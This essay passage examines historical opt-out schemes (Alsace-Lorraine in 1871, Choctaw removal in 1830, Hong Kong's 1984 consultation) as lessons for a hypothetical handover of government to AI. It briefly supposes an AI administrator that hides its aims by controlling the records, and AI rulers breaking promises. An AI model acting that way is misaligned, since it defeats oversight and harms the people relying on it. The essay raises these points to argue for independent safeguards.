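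The option worked fairly well for those who could use it. They kept their citizenship, and many settled just over the new border or around Paris. It was much less useful to anyone whose case was unclear. French and German officials disagreed for decades about the status of married women and minors who had made declarations. Hartmann reproduces a letter about Jérôme Jacques, a young worker at the Saint-Louis crystal works in Lorraine. Someone, presumably his father, had opted for France on his behalf. Because so many workers had emigrated, the company persuaded the father to leave his son at the works, but the authorities then ordered the boy's expulsion. His employer protested that the works were losing still more people.

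Both governments received declarations, but people inside the annexed territory had to declare to the German district director or, in Metz and Strasbourg, to the director of police. German officials therefore judged whether people had properly refused German rule. French officials kept rival lists, so there was at least a record outside German control. Nobody outside the council's scheme would be keeping such a list.

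### What an option does not ask

On 1 March 1871, when the French National Assembly met in Bordeaux to vote on the preliminary peace, the region's deputies declared that an agreement disposing of them without their consent was null and void. The Assembly approved the peace by 546 votes to 107. The final treaty set out the terms of the option two months later, so the deputies weren't rejecting the option as inadequate. But they objected to two governments deciding where Alsace belonged, and a choice of where to live couldn't meet that objection.

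The historian Numa Fustel de Coulanges had made the case for a vote in October 1870, in an open letter to the German historian Theodor Mommsen. Mommsen had argued that Alsace was German by language and descent. Fustel answered that people belong to the nation they feel they belong to, and that no population should join a state without its free consent. That year the German historian Heinrich von Treitschke wrote that Germans knew better than the Alsatians what was good for them, and wanted to give them back their true selves even against their will. This is close to the argument that AI rule needs nobody's consent if it is wise enough. Treitschke was at least as confident in German government as Bentham's Bulldog is in future AI.

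Ernest Renan's 1882 lecture *What Is a Nation?* is the best-known form of the argument for consent. He called a nation's existence a daily plebiscite, meaning that it depends on people continuing to want to live together. He concluded that where a border is in dispute, the people who live there should decide. This counts against the council, though the phrase "daily plebiscite" alone might seem to support it, since people who stay where they are could be casting a silent vote each day.

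Neither writer discussed the option clause at length in these works, but it presumably wouldn't have satisfied them. A vote could have kept Alsace in France, whereas the option only let residents leave. Even if all 1.6 million had left, Germany would still have had the land, with its fortresses and factories.

In 1874 the region's first deputies in the German parliament tried again, when Édouard Teutsch moved that the people of Alsace-Lorraine should vote on the annexation. The parliament rejected the motion. The bishop of Strasbourg, also a deputy, told the parliament that Catholics did not mean to question the treaty. Some Alsatians had evidently accepted German rule, but without a vote nobody could say how many.

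Votes could also fail to give residents a real choice. Savoy approved its transfer to France in April 1860 by 130,533 votes to 235, but the rulers of France and Piedmont-Sardinia had signed the treaty a month earlier, and voters knew the deal was done.

The best arrangement of this kind was in Schleswig after the First World War. In 1866, Prussia had promised the people in the north a vote on rejoining Denmark but never held it. The Treaty of Versailles required one. In 1920, about three-quarters of the voters in the northern zone chose Denmark and about four-fifths in the next zone chose Germany, so the border was drawn between them. Anyone born in a zone could vote there, even if they had moved away, but newcomers who had settled since 1900 could not. Inhabitants who ended up in the country they did not want could still opt for the other nationality and move.

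Combining a vote with an option addresses more of the schoolteacher's complaint than either would alone. It worked because there were two existing countries to choose between and the border could be drawn almost anywhere. A handover to AI couldn't copy it exactly, because a village may vote to stay under human government but can't vote for the whole world to do so.

France didn't follow the same principle when it recovered Alsace-Lorraine. According to the treaty text published by the Office of the Historian, people who had lost French nationality in 1871 regained it automatically, as did most of their descendants. The exceptions included those descended through their father from a German who had moved to the region after 15 July 1870. France also expelled nearly half of the region's 300,000 Germans, according to Archives d'Alsace's *Les flux de population*. In December 1918, after seeing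 cheering crowds in Strasbourg, President Raymond Poincaré declared that the plebiscite had taken place.

The crowds may well have reflected what most people wanted. But a real vote would have raised hard questions about whether the German settlers and the families who had left in 1872 should take part. Hartmann notes that German immigrants made up about a sixth of the population by 1910. Any attempt to reverse a handover to AI decades later would face the same dispute, over whether AI systems or digital minds should vote and whether the grandchildren of those who refused the handover should.

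### The Choctaw, 1830

The Choctaw could opt out by staying rather than by leaving. In the Treaty of Dancing Rabbit Creek, signed in September 1830, the Choctaw Nation gave up its remaining land east of the Mississippi River, more than ten million acres by the Nation's own later count, and agreed to move west. Article 14 made an exception for families who wished to remain.

The Choctaw chose under pressure. Mississippi had extended its laws over their territory, and the treaty's preamble, in the text published by the U.S. government, records that the President had said he could not protect them from those laws. The preamble presents the sale as a way for the Choctaw to live under their own laws. Another copy of the treaty notes that this paragraph was not ratified, so the final agreement omitted the President's admission, which explained why they were selling.

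A family could therefore keep its land or its self-government, but not both. Those who went west would live under Choctaw law in a place they didn't know, while those who stayed would become citizens of a state that had just abolished their government's authority.

The terms looked generous. A head of family who told the government's agent within six months of ratification that he or she wanted to stay would receive 640 acres, plus 320 for each unmarried child over ten living at home and 160 for each younger child. After five years on the land, the family would own it outright. The article probably made the treaty easier to sign, because nobody had to agree to removal personally.

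*Land Claims, &c. under 14th Article Choctaw Treaty*, an 1836 report to Congress by the House Committee on Indian Affairs, describes how the agent, William Ward, did the job. The government ratified the treaty in February 1831 but sent Ward no instructions until late May, so people had less than three of their six months left. One group followed Choctaw custom and gave him bundles of sticks that stood for the names of people who wanted to stay. He threw the sticks away and told the group there were too many of them and they must go west. In June he wrote to the War Department that more than two hundred people had applied at a single council and that he had "put them off" because he thought opponents of the treaty had prompted them to apply.

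Ward gave a milder account to a committee of the Mississippi legislature. He said that he had refused only people who tried to apply on behalf of others, and that perhaps one loose sheet with a few names on it was lost. But the register he sent to Washington, after repeated requests, was a few sheets of letter paper fastened together, listing 69 heads of families. Two other lists in his office didn't match it or each other.

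According to *Iti Fabvssa*, the Choctaw Nation's series on Choctaw history, Ward sometimes hid from applicants and threatened others with violence. The judges who examined the evidence half a century later largely agreed. Their findings, set out in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Choctaw Nation v. United States* (1886), were that Ward was unfit for the post and insulted people to keep them from applying. After the deadline, government agents told families who weren't on the register that soldiers would drive them out and take their children.

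The government then sold the land. In 1833 it appointed George Martin to mark out the families' plots, and in September he learned that public sales would begin in October. He had no maps of the territory, which measured 350 miles by 150. He reserved land for the people on Ward's lists and turned the rest away. When the government finally let the others submit evidence, 520 more heads of families came forward. By then, many were relying on white speculators, who reportedly expected half of any land they secured.

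| What happened to the families | Heads of families |
|---|---|
| Appeared on the register Ward sent to Washington | 69 |
| Received land under Article 14 | 143 |
| Received certificates for public land elsewhere | 1,150 |
| Had their claims rejected | 292 |

The judges found that 191 of the 292 rejected families had also met the conditions or tried to, and lost their rights because of the agents. So of nearly 1,500 families with a good claim, fewer than one in ten got the land Article 14 promised, and fewer than one in twenty were on Ward's register.

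The government had sold the families' land, and the certificates it offered in return were a poor substitute. They gave the families the right to claim land elsewhere in Mississippi or in three other states. The government held back half of the certificates until the holders set out for the west, so families who had lost the right to stay could get their full compensation only by leaving. The Nation claimed that the certificates the families did receive brought in only $118,400 for some 700,000 acres, or about 17 cents an acre. The government valued the same land at $1.25 an acre when it calculated what it had paid them. According to the findings, the families accepted because they were destitute and powerless to insist on anything better.

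About 5,000 Choctaw were still in Mississippi in 1838, most of them without the land they were owed, and their descendants have a reservation there today. But Article 14 did little for the treaty's standing. In 1853 the Choctaw legislature said its people had always been dissatisfied with how the treaty came about, because circumstances had forced them into it. In 1886 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that when the strong have power over people they owe protection to, their promises must be read according to justice and reason. It awarded the Nation the proceeds from its land on the terms the Senate had proposed in 1859. By then 56 years had passed since the treaty, and most of the people who had tried to register with Ward must have been dead.

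Ward's main fault was that he worked for the side that wanted the Choctaw gone. When more people asked to stay than his employers expected, he treated this as a problem for him to solve. A good AI system would probably do the job better than Ward, since it would not lose papers, would understand applications in any language, and could survey Mississippi quickly. But if it had the same aim, it would be harder to catch, because we would need accurate records to catch it and it would be the one keeping them.

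The House Committee on Indian Affairs held that any intelligible sign of wanting to stay should have been enough, whether a letter, a message through a chief or a bundle of sticks, and that a name missing from the register didn't prove that its owner had never applied. The council could adopt the same rule by putting the burden of proof on itself. The judges in 1886 could award money but couldn't return the farms, so the council would also need somebody independent to hear claims before it gave anything away.

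### Hong Kong, 1984 to 1997

Britain did ask people in Hong Kong what they thought. It held 92% of the territory on a lease that ran out in 1997, and the UK government (1984) concluded that the rest could not survive alone. China refused to let British administration continue in any form. After two years of confidential talks, the two governments published a draft agreement, the Joint Declaration, in September 1984. Britain would hand over the territory in 1997, and China promised to leave Hong Kong's capitalist system, way of life and freedoms unchanged for fifty years.

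Hong Kong's five and a half million residents could comment on whether the agreement was acceptable overall, but nobody could change the text. The British government told them that the only alternative was a return to China with no agreement. It said that this choice resulted from Hong Kong's history and that Britain had not imposed it.

That may have been true. Britain had a lease with an end date, and it couldn't have defended Hong Kong against China. But it meant that the consultation measured only whether people preferred the agreement to Chinese rule without promises. Even a person who dreaded Chinese rule had good reason to call the agreement acceptable. The council's 97% would have the same weakness if people accepted only because the handover was coming anyway.

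An Assessment Office collected opinions for just over seven weeks in 1984. A serving Hong Kong official ran it under the governor's authority, with about 50 staff on loan from the civil service. Two outside monitors, a former British civil servant and a Hong Kong judge, observed its work and reported separately to London. The council would do well to have similar monitors, although the British government chose these two as well.

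The Assessment Office invited people to write to a post office box and ignored anonymous letters. It promised not to publish personal details, and its advertisements said that letters from individuals would be destroyed by mid-1985. Members of the local legislature still worried about what would happen to the records, and the Hong Kong government announced that it would keep unpublished letters under seal until it destroyed them. The worry was reasonable, because someone who signed a letter against Chinese rule would be living under it thirteen years later. People who refused AI rule would have more reason to worry if they wrote to a council whose records would pass to AI systems.

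The office received submissions from 1,815 individuals, about one resident in 3,000, and from 679 organisations. It also considered 23 opinion surveys, press comment and reports of public discussions. It concluded that most people in Hong Kong found the agreement acceptable. The monitors endorsed this conclusion without reservation, but they also remarked that the acceptance came with an "agenda" of reservations and questions, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Future of Hong Kong* (1984), a file of internal papers. Some people called the exercise a charade or a farce. In a draft of their report, in the same file, the monitors answered that the many people they had heard discussing the agreement with care didn't see it that way.

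The office's conclusion is believable, but the office did not ask whether people wanted Hong Kong to become part of China, and it held no vote. The International Commission of Jurists' *Countdown to 1997* (1992) said that Hong Kong's six million people had never been asked to consent to the transfer. Both the office's conclusion and this statement can be true, since most people may have accepted the terms of the transfer without being asked to approve the transfer itself.

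People who didn't trust the promises could leave, but only if another country would admit them. Most Hong Kong people with British nationality had no right to live in Britain, though under a memorandum published by the UK government they could keep using British passports after 1997 and ask for consular help in third countries. Canada, Australia and the United States took mainly people with qualifications, money or relatives there. By the Hong Kong government's estimates, emigration rose from about 20,000 a year in the early 1980s to about 66,000 in 1992. Even at that peak, little more than 1% of the population left in a year, and the number depended more on who could get a visa than on who wanted to go.

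After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Britain offered full citizenship to 50,000 selected Hong Kong households. It favoured people with skills, education and good English, such as managers, engineers and senior police officers, and wanted to persuade them to stay. If they knew they could leave at any time, they could wait and see. A secure exit can therefore make people more willing to live under a new ruler, and the council could use that argument to defend an opt-out that never closes. But Britain gave the exit to the people Hong Kong most needed. A cleaner who was just as afraid got nothing, much as the engineers would have more bargaining power than the schoolteacher early in a handover.

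The two governments set up a joint group to discuss the transfer, but it had no power to supervise anything and its work ended in 2000. In 2020 China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong. Britain called the law a clear breach of the Joint Declaration, and China rejected the accusation. Britain couldn't enforce the agreement, but since 2021 it has offered visas to people from Hong Kong who kept a form of British nationality after 1997, and to their families. Well over 100,000 people have moved.

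Those families got a way out 37 years after the consultation, and it depended on a country that the new ruler didn't control. If AI systems broke their promises to the people who had accepted their rule, those people would have such a country to turn to only if the council had left one that was strong enough to take them in without the AI systems' permission.
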